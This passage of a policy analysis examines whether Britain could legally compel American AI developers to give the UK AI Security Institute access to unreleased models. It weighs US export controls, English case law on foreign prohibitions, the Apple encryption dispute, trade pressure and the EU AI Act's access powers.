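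Neither government has published any terms for the restored access. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long it would last, he warned about the "permanence of any outcome" for a country that relies on someone else's technology. He then said he was very confident that, "as a consequence of the conversations we've had", AISI would be able to test the latest models. A new request from the White House could undo any understanding reached in those conversations.

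### Whether a legal duty would damage trust

The first argument against compulsion is that developers already give AISI a lot voluntarily. A notice could require a company to hand over its model, but a legal duty to be helpful would be much harder to write. A company that now answers AISI's questions the same afternoon might instead send them to its lawyers and supply only what the notice required.

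Confidentiality is also part of the arrangement. In January, when an MP asked which companies had given AISI their latest models before release, Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament. Companies can show AISI an unfinished model with some confidence that its faults will stay private. A regulator that can punish companies may have to publish its decisions and defend them in court, and developers might then withhold the most embarrassing results or wait until a model was nearly finished before sharing it.

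Ministers have long preferred to present AISI as a scientific body. When asked in October 2025 whether it would receive binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra stressed its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" into serious risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A separate regulator could issue notices while AISI remained an adviser, as the Commons business committee proposes. That might preserve some goodwill, but developers would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator.

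Supporters of compulsion can answer that trust in AISI was not enough to secure access in September. Anthropic had worked closely with the institute for years, but Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations. The White House's request to the two companies concerned their nationality and the security of US systems, and no reported version of it included a complaint about AISI's conduct. If good relations with a developer cannot secure access when Washington objects, Britain has less to lose by risking them.

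A legal duty to share the model would also help the company refuse an informal White House request to withhold it, because the company could say that complying would break the law in an important market. Officials would then have to drop the request or find a legal power to forbid the transfer, and the company could challenge a formal order in court more easily than a phone call.

The company might still prefer paying a British penalty to complying. If US officials approve its partner programmes and can impose export orders, it could easily lose more by offending them than by disobeying a British regulator. A notice with a small fine would therefore give it an excuse to comply but little incentive. The argument for compulsion is strongest when the penalty is large and US objections are fairly mild.

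The events of the autumn support the claim that voluntary access can fail for reasons beyond AISI's control, but not the stronger claim that the voluntary system had collapsed. OpenAI gave Astra to AISI at about the same time as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and diplomacy reportedly reversed the request within weeks. No one has tested whether a notice would have made Anthropic or OpenAI behave differently, because neither company had a duty under British law to share anything.

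The limited evidence on the danger to trust suggests that talk of legal powers does not immediately destroy cooperation. Developers did not publicly withdraw from testing after ministers tabled the October clause that could reach foreign AI firms. But the clause was narrower than a general power to demand models and had not become law, and a company might react much more strongly to its first notice.

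Pressure and cooperation have also coexisted in American politics. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four private evaluators deep access to its models, including unfinished versions and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked this to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading American AI companies signed with Trump in September. The offer followed months of damaging disclosures about its agents. Goodwill may have played a part, but it was plainly not the only motive. In this case, however, the pressure came from the company's own government, whereas a British notice would sometimes conflict with that government's interests.

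A notice could also be too slow. If a regulator had served one with a 28-day deadline on the day of Politico's report, the deadline would have fallen on 22 October, ten days after Narayan announced that access was secure. A standing duty to give AISI every new model before release would avoid that delay, but it would also put developers in conflict with the White House whenever US agencies had not finished their own tests.

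Two researchers at the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, instead recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access directly with other governments. This addresses the weakness exposed in the autumn, because the promise would come from the government that had interrupted access. To improve on the 2024 memorandum, an agreement would have to cover models explicitly and commit the White House as well as the Commerce Department. It could also set the order of testing, with a time limit on any period in which the US tests first. Trump's officials would have to want such an agreement, and when they restored access in October they did not publicly promise to keep it open.

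## A developer under a UK order and a US prohibition at once

An American developer that could not obey both governments would probably obey its own and ask the British courts to excuse it. English judges take a real risk of punishment abroad seriously, but they do not treat foreign law as decisive and have sometimes ordered companies to break it. American courts are unlikely to be more accommodating, because a British order is not an established defence to an unlicensed export.

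### A 28-day notice and a 90-day licence decision

Suppose Parliament has given AISI the power to issue access notices. On 1 March 2027 AISI serves one on a developer in California, demanding a copy of an unreleased model's weights within 28 days. By then the US government requires a licence for the transfer, under either a published rule or a letter to the company. The developer applies on 3 March. If BIS uses its full 90 days, the developer will not get a decision until 1 June, 64 days after the British deadline of 29 March.

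If BIS intends to refuse the application, it must tell the developer why and allow 20 days for a reply. The developer can appeal a refusal within the Commerce Department, but an appeal does not normally suspend it. While the application is pending, the developer can ask AISI for more time, offer tests on its own servers and preserve the model version AISI wants to examine. A British court would treat these steps as evidence that the company had tried to comply.

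The developer might first argue that the notice does not bind it. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court cancelled a notice that the Serious Fraud Office had served on KBR, an American engineering company, for documents held abroad. The court presumed that Parliament does not legislate for foreign companies' conduct abroad unless it makes that intention clear, and found no such intention in the fraud statute. The Court of Appeal later read the competition regulator's powers more broadly in a case about BMW and Volkswagen. An access statute that expressly covered foreign developers and weights held abroad would avoid most of this argument.

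### How English courts treat a foreign prohibition

If the notice does bind the developer, the developer's next argument is that obeying would be a crime in the United States. The starting point is *Brannigan v Davison* (1996), a New Zealand appeal to the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories. Witnesses at a New Zealand inquiry had refused to answer questions because disclosure was an offence in the Cook Islands, where the companies concerned were registered. They relied on the privilege against self-incrimination, the right not to give answers that would expose them to prosecution.

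The court held that the privilege "does not run where the criminal or penal sanctions arise under a foreign law". Otherwise a foreign legislature could keep evidence from a domestic court by making it a crime to give that evidence. But Lord Nicholls, who gave the judgment, also thought it would be harsh to ignore what might happen to the witness abroad, and expected a judge to have some discretion. The inquiry's statute allowed for such discretion. According to vLex's *European Pacific Group Ltd v KPMG Peat Marwick; KMPG v Davison*, the statute punished people who refused to give evidence without "sufficient cause" or "just excuse".

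The American ban on the transfer therefore would not automatically entitle a developer to refuse a British notice, but the developer could ask a court to consider the risk of prosecution in the US. In *Volaw Trust and Corporate Services Ltd v Comptroller of Taxes* (2019), the Privy Council applied the same rule to written notices. Jersey's tax authority had given a trust company 30 days to produce documents for a Norwegian investigation, and failing to comply without reasonable excuse was an offence. The company feared that the documents would incriminate it in Norway. A developer's complaint would be more direct, because handing over the weights would itself be the American offence, as disclosure was in the Cook Islands. English courts usually follow the Privy Council but do not have to, and in English civil proceedings a 1968 statute already limits the privilege against self-incrimination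 to offences under UK law.

The leading English authority on the discretion is the Court of Appeal's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2019). An Iranian bank was suing the British government for about $1.7 billion over unlawful financial restrictions. The government wanted to know which customers appeared in the bank's documents, and both sides agreed that revealing their names would break Iranian law. The court held that it could order disclosure even if complying would break foreign criminal law, though it would not do so lightly. A judge had to weigh the actual risk of prosecution against the importance of the documents to a fair trial.

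The court ordered the bank to reveal the names to a restricted group of lawyers, officials and experts. It said that judges can use such safeguards to reduce harm to foreign interests, and that foreign prosecutors might reasonably show restraint towards someone obeying an English order. According to the Law Gazette, the court was unmoved by the bank's warning that it would not comply, and called the threat "deeply unattractive".

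Foreign law does sometimes prevail. The trial judge had also considered documents from the bank's Turkish branch and found the risk of prosecution in Turkey serious enough to justify withholding the customers' names. The bank then dropped its Turkish claim, so the Court of Appeal did not review that ruling.

### The closest match to a refused licence

A more recent case is closer to the developer's position because American regulators had expressly refused permission to disclose some documents. In *Persons Identified in Schedule 1 v Standard Chartered plc* (High Court, 2025), investors claiming about £1.5 billion wanted documents that the bank had exchanged with its supervisors, and reports it had filed about suspicious transactions. The US Federal Reserve and New York's financial regulator allowed the bank to show lawyers about 3,215 internal documents that mentioned their supervision. They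 refused permission for other documents, and by the hearing fewer than 250 remained in dispute, including some covered by Singaporean law.

The judge ordered the bank to disclose the American documents to a restricted group. Cooley's *Disclosure*, a law firm's account of the case, reports the judge's view that the bank had "got nowhere near" showing a real risk of prosecution over the supervisory documents. The reports of suspicious transactions were more sensitive. American law allows up to five years in prison for disclosing them without authority, according to Casemine's *Real Risk of Foreign Prosecution, Not Regulatory Confidentiality Alone, Justifies Withholding Disclosure*. But the bank's expert had not estimated how likely the authorities were to punish a bank that had asked for permission, opposed disclosure in court and then obeyed an English order.

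The Court of Appeal upheld the order on 5 December 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Court of Appeal upholds Order for Standard Chartered to disclose documents* (2026). It also clarified that a company does not have to prove that prosecution is more likely than not, or point to an earlier prosecution on similar facts, although the absence of one counts against the company. A risk of civil or regulatory penalties generally carries less weight than a risk of prosecution. The parties settled before the court published its judgment, so the case probably never tested how the American authorities would react.

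A refusal from BIS would therefore not be enough without evidence that the US government would actually punish the developer for obeying a binding British order. American officials could easily supply that evidence by stating in writing that they would prosecute or fine the company whatever a British court decided. A judge would then want to know whether the developer had asked for the statement.

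### Why weights are different from bank documents

The developer could distinguish the disclosure cases on several grounds, although they might suggest that AISI would usually win. Bank Mellat had chosen to sue in London. In an earlier case that the Court of Appeal discussed, Mr Justice Hoffmann cancelled an order for documents at the New York head office of an American bank that was not a party to the case. He contrasted the bank with foreigners who "join the game" of English litigation, who he said must follow local rules. A developer that had received an access notice would be more like the American bank. AISI could reply that the developer had joined the British market and that Parliament had written rules for it.

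The foreign government would also have different interests. Iran owned a substantial share of Bank Mellat and stood to gain if the bank's claim succeeded, which made a prosecution for helping that claim less likely. The US government would gain nothing from a British copy of the weights, and its refusal of a licence would show that it considered the transfer unacceptable. The suspicious-transaction reports in the Standard Chartered case were also old, and the bank had already shared some of them with American authorities. The weights of an unreleased model would be new, and their transfer would be the danger the US government wanted to prevent.

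Safeguards would help AISI less than they helped the investors. Letting only a few lawyers see documents resolves most of a regulator's concern about publicity. AISI could similarly let only vetted staff access the weights, in a guarded building, but that would not be enough if BIS objected to any foreign government holding a copy.

The developer's best argument is probably that AISI does not need a copy of the weights. The courts weigh the risk of punishment abroad against the importance of the material, and most of AISI's tests can run on the developer's servers. A judge could reasonably excuse the company from handing over the weights but still expect it to provide remote access. If the US prohibited remote access too, as it did in June 2026, AISI's need would be much stronger, because it could not test the model without access. But the risk of American punishment would be just as serious,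 and none of the disclosure cases involved a foreign prohibition imposed so recently to protect national security.

### Reasonable excuse and the Investigatory Powers Act

The bank cases were civil litigation, in which a judge decides whether to order disclosure. With a statutory notice, Parliament gives that decision to a minister or regulator. A court would normally become involved if the developer challenged the notice by judicial review, which tests whether a public body has acted lawfully, or if AISI tried to enforce it. Much would depend on what excuse for non-compliance the statute allowed.

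Many information statutes punish only a failure to comply "without reasonable excuse". The Competition Act 1998 uses this wording for the competition regulator's penalties, and the Criminal Justice Act 1987 for the Serious Fraud Office's notices. The test is objective: whether it was reasonable for someone in that position not to comply. A serious risk of imprisonment in the United States could qualify, and the factors in the disclosure cases would help a court decide. But neither *Brannigan* nor *Bank Mellat* decided how a British reasonable-excuse clause applies to a foreign export ban.

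The developer's excuse can also end while its duty to hand over the weights continues. If BIS granted the licence on 1 June, the developer could no longer rely on US law and would have to send the weights promptly. Similarly, under the Online Safety Act 2023, a company charged with failing to comply with an information notice has a defence if it could not reasonably comply on time but has since taken all reasonable steps to do so. This defence fits a delayed licence well, but it fits a permanent refusal less well unless the court accepts that there was nothing more the developer could reasonably have done.

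The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs interception and other surveillance, deals with foreign law directly. Section 43 requires a telecommunications operator that receives an interception warrant to take only reasonably practicable steps. If the operator is outside the UK and would have to act abroad, any assessment of what is reasonably practicable must take account of restrictions under the law of the country where it would act, and of how far the operator could carry out the warrant without breaking them. Section 85 has a similar rule for communications data, such as records of who contacted whom and when. Ministers reportedly used a different part of the Act for their order to Apple.

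The same wording would suit an access statute. AISI and the courts would have to consider American export law, but that law would not automatically defeat the notice. If the US objected only to the export of the weights, the duty to look for a lawful alternative would favour remote tests. Parliament would need to change the wording for weights already in Britain, because these sections cover only foreign operators acting abroad. They would not cover a British subsidiary transferring American weights within London, even though US law might forbid the transfer.

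### What the US could do to the developer

The developer would take an American prohibition seriously because of the penalties for an unlicensed export. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, each wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, and individuals can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years. To prove wilfulness, prosecutors generally have to show that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, which would be easy after BIS had refused a licence. Both the engineer who uploaded the weights and the executive who approved the transfer could be at risk.

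BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent to break the law. The maximum for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $374,474 after the 2025 inflation adjustment. The transaction value is harder to calculate for weights, because AISI would not be buying them. If BIS valued them at a training cost of $1 billion, the maximum would be $2 billion. The developer would argue that a free transfer under a legal notice had little or no transaction value.

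In 2023 the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS a $300 million penalty over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. BIS can also withdraw a company's export privileges, which would badly damage a developer that ships servers or weights to data centres abroad.

A British fine could be larger than the American one. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If an access statute set the same limit, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of $5 billion. Britain could collect it from the company's British assets, but American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign fines. The company's executives and most of its property would probably be in the United States, so American penalties would be harder to avoid than British ones.

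### Whether British compulsion excuses an American offence

In an American court, the developer could argue that Britain had compelled the transfer. The doctrine of foreign sovereign compulsion, which comes mainly from antitrust law, protects a company from liability for something a foreign government forced it to do. In the best-known success, *Interamerican Refining v Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), oil companies had stopped supplying an American refiner because Venezuela had ordered them to. A federal court in Delaware ruled for the companies, treating their conduct as effectively Venezuela's own.

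The defence has strict limits even in antitrust. The foreign government must have compelled the conduct, not merely approved or encouraged it. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2017 guidelines, the defence also covers only conduct that a company can carry out entirely within the foreign country. An access notice with a large penalty would satisfy the first condition, but the developer would probably fail the second, because an upload from California to London begins in the United States.

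Companies have sometimes succeeded with related arguments outside antitrust. In *Société Internationale v Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company sued to recover assets that the US government had seized during the Second World War, but could not produce certain bank records without risking prosecution in Switzerland. The Supreme Court called fear of prosecution "a weighty excuse" and held that the trial court should not have dismissed the claim, since the company had acted in good faith. American age-discrimination law also exempts employers when complying would break the law of the country where the workplace is. The broadcaster RFE/RL used this exemption successfully in 1995 in a case about staff in Munich. But *Rogers* only kept a company from losing its claim for failing to produce evidence, and RFE/RL relied on an exemption that Congress had enacted.

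The closest criminal case is *United States v Brodie* (2001), in which prosecutors charged people connected with an American chemical company over sales to Cuba. The defendants pointed to Canadian and British laws against obeying the American embargo. A federal court in Pennsylvania refused to dismiss the charges because those laws did not require anyone to sell to Cuba. A developer would be in a stronger position on that point, since an access notice would require the transfer itself. But the developer would still have to explain why an American court should allow a foreign government to authorise an export from the United States.

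The 2018 legislation's section on foreign boycotts has an exception for some Americans who live abroad and obey local law. Congress did not write a similar exception into the licensing rules, which suggests that it did not mean foreign compulsion to excuse an unlicensed export. No court appears to have accepted compulsion as a defence to such an export in a reported case. BIS might reduce a civil penalty because of the British pressure, or prosecutors might decide not to bring charges, but the developer would be relying on their discretion.

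### The Siberian pipeline dispute

Britain and the United States came close to this kind of conflict in 1982. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. John Brown Engineering, a British company in Clydebank, had already agreed to supply the pipeline with 21 turbines for about £104 million. It built them to General Electric designs, with American rotors.

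Margaret Thatcher's government objected to the US stopping British companies from fulfilling existing contracts, and used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 in response. The Act applies when another country's trade controls threaten British trading interests and extend beyond that country's territory to people who do business in Britain. A minister can forbid those people to comply with the controls, and knowingly disobeying is an offence punishable by a fine.

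The trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, made an order against the American controls on 30 June. On 2 August he directed four companies not to comply with them. Three were subsidiaries of American companies: Smith International (North Sea), Baker Oil Tools (UK) and AAF. The fourth was John Brown, which began shipping turbines in early September.

On 9 September the US Commerce Department barred John Brown from receiving American oil and gas equipment and technology. This was a serious threat because the company had American rotors for only six of the 21 turbines. The British direction had protected the company legally at home, but not from American retaliation. The department took similar action against companies in France, Italy and West Germany.

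One of these was Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, which had shipped compressors after the French government ordered it to. Its case could have tested whether foreign compulsion excuses a breach of American export controls, but a federal court in Washington refused emergency relief and the dispute ended before any final ruling. A Dutch court did rule on the ban in September. It ordered Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver seismic equipment meant for the Soviet Union, and held that the American ban was no excuse.

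Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November, and the Commerce Department withdrew its measures against the European companies. He announced that the allies had agreed to coordinate economic policy towards the Soviet Union more closely, though France denied being part of any such agreement. The dispute ended through diplomacy after almost five months, without a decision on whether a company could rely on one government's order to escape the other's penalties.

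### When the company and the technology are American

In 1982 the British government was protecting companies operating in Britain from American controls on what they did there. An access notice for weights in California would reverse these roles, because Britain would be trying to control an American company's conduct in the United States. The US government would then be better placed than Britain to make the objection to foreign interference that Thatcher's government made.

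The 1980 Act would not help much either. It covers foreign controls only as they apply outside the foreign country's territory, so a minister could not use it against an American ban on uploading weights from California. It also exempts foreign companies from criminal liability for anything they do outside Britain in breach of its directions. And a minister would have to explain how losing a safety test threatened Britain's trading interests, which were much easier to identify in a £104 million turbine contract.

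The Act is better suited to weights already in Britain. If Google DeepMind held a model in London and BIS forbade its transfer to AISI, the American order would apply to a British company's conduct on British soil. It would be in much the same position as the three American-owned subsidiaries in 1982. A minister could direct the company not to comply with the American order, and the access notice would require it to hand over the model. Google could still face penalties in the United States, and its American staff could stop sending new models to London. John Brown was similarly vulnerable because it depended on General Electric for parts.

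An American developer with no weights in Britain would have more reason to obey Washington than John Brown did. John Brown risked losing American supplies and had most of its business and workforce outside the United States. The developer would risk criminal charges in the country where its managers live. Britain could threaten its sales to British customers, but the developer could leave the market.

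### Refusal by published rule, by letter and by request

If a published rule prohibited the transfer and BIS had refused a licence, the developer would have a good excuse for withholding a copy. It could easily prove the prohibition and could cite BIS's enforcement record as evidence that the risk was real. A British court would probably not punish the developer if it had applied promptly, disclosed the refusal and offered remote tests that met most of AISI's needs. If BIS had not decided by 29 March, the excuse would cover only the delay. A developer that never applied for a licence would have a much weaker case, because it could not show that the US would have refused.

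A letter to one company would bind it just as firmly, and the company would find it harder to claim later that it had broken American law by mistake. The British court would need to see the letter, perhaps in a private hearing, and hear evidence about its legal basis. A letter with a doubtful legal basis could still support an excuse, because the courts ask about the actual risk of punishment. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had strong arguments that remote use was not an export, but it would have risked prosecution by acting on them. The court might also ask whether the developer had sought a licence or challenged the letter in the United States. A developer that had encouraged officials to send the letter would have trouble showing good faith.

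An informal request from the White House would usually provide the weakest excuse. Complying with the UK notice would break no American law, so a court would have no foreign offence to weigh against AISI's need for access. The developer could argue that refusing the White House might lose it business, and an English court could consider that under a broadly worded excuse. But in the disclosure cases even official civil penalties generally carried less weight than prosecution, and political disfavour would probably carry less still. If Parliament had copied the defence in the Online Safety Act, the request would be almost useless as an excuse, because the developer could have complied on time.

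A request could still be a reasonable excuse for a short delay. Suppose US officials asked for another ten days to fix vulnerabilities the model had revealed in government systems, and AISI could still finish its tests before release. A judge might well decline to punish a developer that told AISI about the request at once and gave it access on the tenth day. The same request would be a poor reason to withhold the model until after launch.

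The developer might also say that a binding letter was likely to follow if it ignored the request. But that would be a reason to transfer the weights before the letter arrived, while doing so was still lawful. If the developer waited and BIS wrote on 5 April, the letter could excuse its failure to comply from that date, but not its failure to meet the 29 March deadline. A developer that preferred to obey Washington would therefore want Washington to turn its request into a binding order before 29 March.

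## Diplomatic and trade pressure on British demands

The US government could avoid a legal conflict by persuading Britain to withdraw an access notice, or not to serve one. This partly worked in 2025, when American objections led Britain to narrow a demand for access to Apple customers' encrypted data. But Britain did not abandon the demand, and Apple is still fighting it.

### The demand for Apple's encrypted backups

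Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which can require it to maintain the ability to give the authorities data when they have a warrant. In January 2025, the Home Office served Apple with a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts a user's iCloud backups so that even Apple cannot read them. According to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*, the Home Office argued that it needed access to such data anywhere in the world to fight terrorism and child abuse.

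The Act forbids a company to reveal a notice without permission, but the Washington Post soon reported this one. In February Apple withdrew the feature from British users. Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings* quotes Apple's statement that it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would. Without the feature, Apple holds the keys to its customers' backups and can hand over the contents under a warrant. The Home Office therefore got some of the access it wanted in Britain, but none to the backups of users abroad who kept the feature.

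American politicians objected mainly on behalf of those users. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, warned that access to Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China", according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Five members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance, opposing a secret hearing. In April 2025 the tribunal refused to keep the existence of Apple's case secret.

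US officials also reportedly examined whether the demand broke the CLOUD Act, according to MacRumors' *UK Court Rejects Government Secrecy in Apple's Fight Against Backdoor Request* (2025). Under an agreement made possible by that 2018 US law, each government can request data directly from the other's companies, but Britain may not target people in the United States. The agreement also gave the US leverage, because Britain uses it far more. By October 2024, British authorities had made more than 20,000 requests under it, while American authorities had made 63.

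On 18 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' encrypted data. Her statement did not rule out a demand limited to British users, and the press reported a new notice of that kind in the autumn. Apple would not comment on the notice but said it was "gravely disappointed" that British customers could not use the feature, according to PYMNTS.

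Apple's first case then ended, and it started another. Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* reported in August 2026 that Apple was challenging a new notice covering British users' backups. This may have been the notice reported the previous autumn or a later one.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the parties could publicly confirm that the Home Office had served a notice on Apple. The ruling also covers a claim by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). Crane's *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (2026) reports that the judges inferred that the government had authorised press briefings. The government had also let Apple brief senior US officials, so it could hardly claim that confirming the notice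 would damage national security.

The notice's terms remain secret, and the tribunal has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). Apple makes five arguments, according to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*. It claims that the power does not extend to intercepting communications outside the UK, and that the Act does not let ministers dictate which security features a company offers. It also complains of inadequate consultation, disproportionate interference with human rights, and worse treatment than other technology companies.

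### What Britain gave up and what it kept

According to the press reports, Britain gave up its demand for data belonging to users in other countries but kept its legal power and a notice covering British users. It has so far kept the details secret. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable in Britain. Apple says it has never built the access the Home Office wanted.

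American pressure therefore changed whose data Britain was demanding over about seven months, without any known order forbidding Apple to comply. The US government could put similar pressure on Britain over an access notice that broke no American law.

### How far the Apple case resembles a demand for a model

Gabbard's main objection would not apply to an access notice. The Home Office wanted to be able to read private backups, including those of Americans, whereas AISI would be examining a company's product and would not need customers' private files unless the notice also covered conversation logs or training data. The developer also would not have to weaken the product its customers use, which Apple says it would have to do to meet the Home Office's demand. American officials would instead object that a foreign government was taking a valuable trade secret, or that spies might steal its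 copy.

A compromise would also be harder to find than in the Apple case. Britain could satisfy much of the American complaint about Apple by limiting its demand to British users, but it couldn't limit a demand for model weights in this way, because the same weights are used to serve people in every country. Britain could agree to test the model on the developer's servers instead of receiving a copy. That would address an objection to Britain holding the weights, but it would not satisfy officials who wanted US agencies to test the model first.

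Secrecy caused a separate dispute with Congress. In September 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, complained to the tribunal about restrictions on what Apple could tell them. They wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff about the matter, but had expressly forbidden the company to discuss it further with Congress (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). They called it "wholly inappropriate" for a foreign executive branch to try to influence the distribution of power within the US government.

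A similar ban would be worse for a developer that needed an export licence, because applying for one would mean telling BIS what it wanted to send to AISI and why. An access statute should therefore let developers discuss a notice with their own government. Apple's public dispute suggests that Parliament should also let them brief Congress. Officials could still keep the tests and any weaknesses they found confidential.

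### Tariffs and the February 2025 memorandum

The US has also used trade measures against foreign rules for technology companies. On 21 February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum on foreign taxes, fines and regulations that he considered unfair to American firms. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes it as a warning that the US would investigate such measures and punish them with tariffs. The memorandum's grounds for a response include any practice that could force an American company to put its intellectual property at risk. A demand for weights fits that description well. Remote testing fits it less well, but the memorandum also lists regulations that could inhibit an American company's growth or intended operation, and officials could interpret that very broadly.

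The memorandum also told the US Trade Representative, who runs American trade policy, to consider reopening investigations into several countries' digital taxes, including Britain's. The British tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from UK users. It applies only to groups with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide, of which more than £25 million comes from UK users.

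The US had already threatened tariffs over this tax. In June 2021 it announced a 25% tariff on British goods worth about $887 million a year, but suspended it immediately to allow negotiations. It dropped the tariff that November after an international agreement on taxing large companies, under which Britain could keep its tax for the time being. Canada later faced stronger pressure. Trump broke off trade talks over its digital tax in June 2025, and Canada cancelled the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

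The dispute over Britain's tax was still unresolved in late October 2026. Kirkwood reports that the US had renewed its campaign by threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Burnham's government had said it was willing to discuss the tax, reportedly aiming to replace it once a global solution was in place. An access notice served during those talks could become part of them, even if it had nothing to do with tax.

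Trump now has less freedom to impose a sudden tariff. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which he had used for many of his tariffs, does not authorise tariffs. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices, but the Trade Representative must investigate first, which can take up to a year. The deadline on a 28-day British notice would usually pass well before the investigation ended.

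However, a threat can work much sooner, and it need not concern AI. Under a trade deal announced in May 2025, the US agreed to charge a 10% tariff on up to 100,000 British cars a year, instead of the 25% it then charged most other countries. The US could threaten to withdraw that concession if Britain refused to cancel an access notice. Carmakers would then have a strong interest in persuading ministers to give way.

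The US has also acted against individuals. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of promoting the censorship of Americans. They included a former EU commissioner and two Britons who led campaigns against online hate and disinformation. That dispute was about speech, but officials who sign demands to American AI companies might reasonably worry about similar treatment.

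### The suspended technology agreement

The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 covered AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy, and companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. The agreement was not legally binding, so either government could stop work on it without breaking a treaty.

The US paused its technology cooperation deal with Britain three months later. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office, said work would resume only when Britain had made "substantial progress" in wider trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. Complaints reported at the time concerned British rules on food and industrial goods. Kirkwood adds online safety regulation and digital taxes. The US was therefore willing to withhold technology cooperation to win concessions on agriculture, and it could similarly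 withhold trade concessions to win one on AI testing.

Work tentatively restarted in February 2026, when officials discussed civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* cites the Financial Times for this and notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. By late October the revival was still partial, according to Kirkwood, with no agreement on the digital tax or online safety rules. Companies had also abandoned some of the investments they had announced with the deal.

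AISI seems to have kept its access to models despite the suspension. Anthropic gave it access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June 2026, when cooperation under the deal had only partly resumed. But ministers who want the whole deal restored have a reason to avoid a new quarrel over American technology companies.

### Source-code clauses and model weights

Britain could also limit its own power to demand models by signing a trade agreement. Many recent agreements forbid governments from requiring companies to disclose source code. Negotiators added these clauses because some governments had made foreign companies reveal their technology before letting them sell their products.

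The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars governments from demanding a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. However, a regulator or court may require a company to hand over its code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

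No source-code clause appears to bind Britain in its treatment of American companies. Britain has accepted such clauses in agreements with the EU and Japan, and in the Pacific trade agreement it joined in December 2024, but the United States is not a party to any of these. In their May 2025 trade deal, Britain and the United States agreed only to negotiate digital trade provisions. If they adopted a source-code clause, whether it covered an access notice would depend on its wording.

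Weights probably do not count as source code under the wording of the North American agreement, because they are produced by training rather than written by programmers. The clause also covers algorithms, but only those "expressed in that source code", and the weights are in a separate file. A developer could still argue that weights are part of an algorithm because they determine the result of each step in the model's calculations. AISI would also need a program to run the weights. The clause would apply if AISI demanded that program's source code, but the developer could avoid the problem by supplying a version that machines can run but people cannot easily read.

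Some newer American trade agreements have broader wording. In October 2025 Malaysia promised not to make American companies hand over technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. That phrase would very probably cover model weights. If Britain accepted the same wording, the US could argue that a British demand for a copy of a model's weights broke a trade agreement, even when no export rule prevented the transfer.

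An exception for regulators might not solve this. An investigation after an accident is clearly a "specific investigation", but routine testing of every new model might not be. Britain would do better to negotiate an express exception for AI safety tests, including those before release. Without one, the US could start a formal trade dispute over the notice, though the developer could not normally use the trade agreement to have the notice cancelled in a British court.

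### The European Union's power of access

The European Union can already compel companies to give it access to AI models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, when a company's written answers do not establish whether it is obeying the Act. The office may also investigate models whose abilities could cause serious harm across the Union. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and it can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

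The Commission may request access through a programming interface, the usual way for outside software to query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights. "Technical means" could cover retraining the model on the developer's servers or reading its internal states, but a developer could dispute whether the phrase covers a copy of the weights on the Commission's own machines. The Commission must state its reasons, legal basis and deadline. Before making a request, it can talk informally with the developer to agree on testing arrangements and security.

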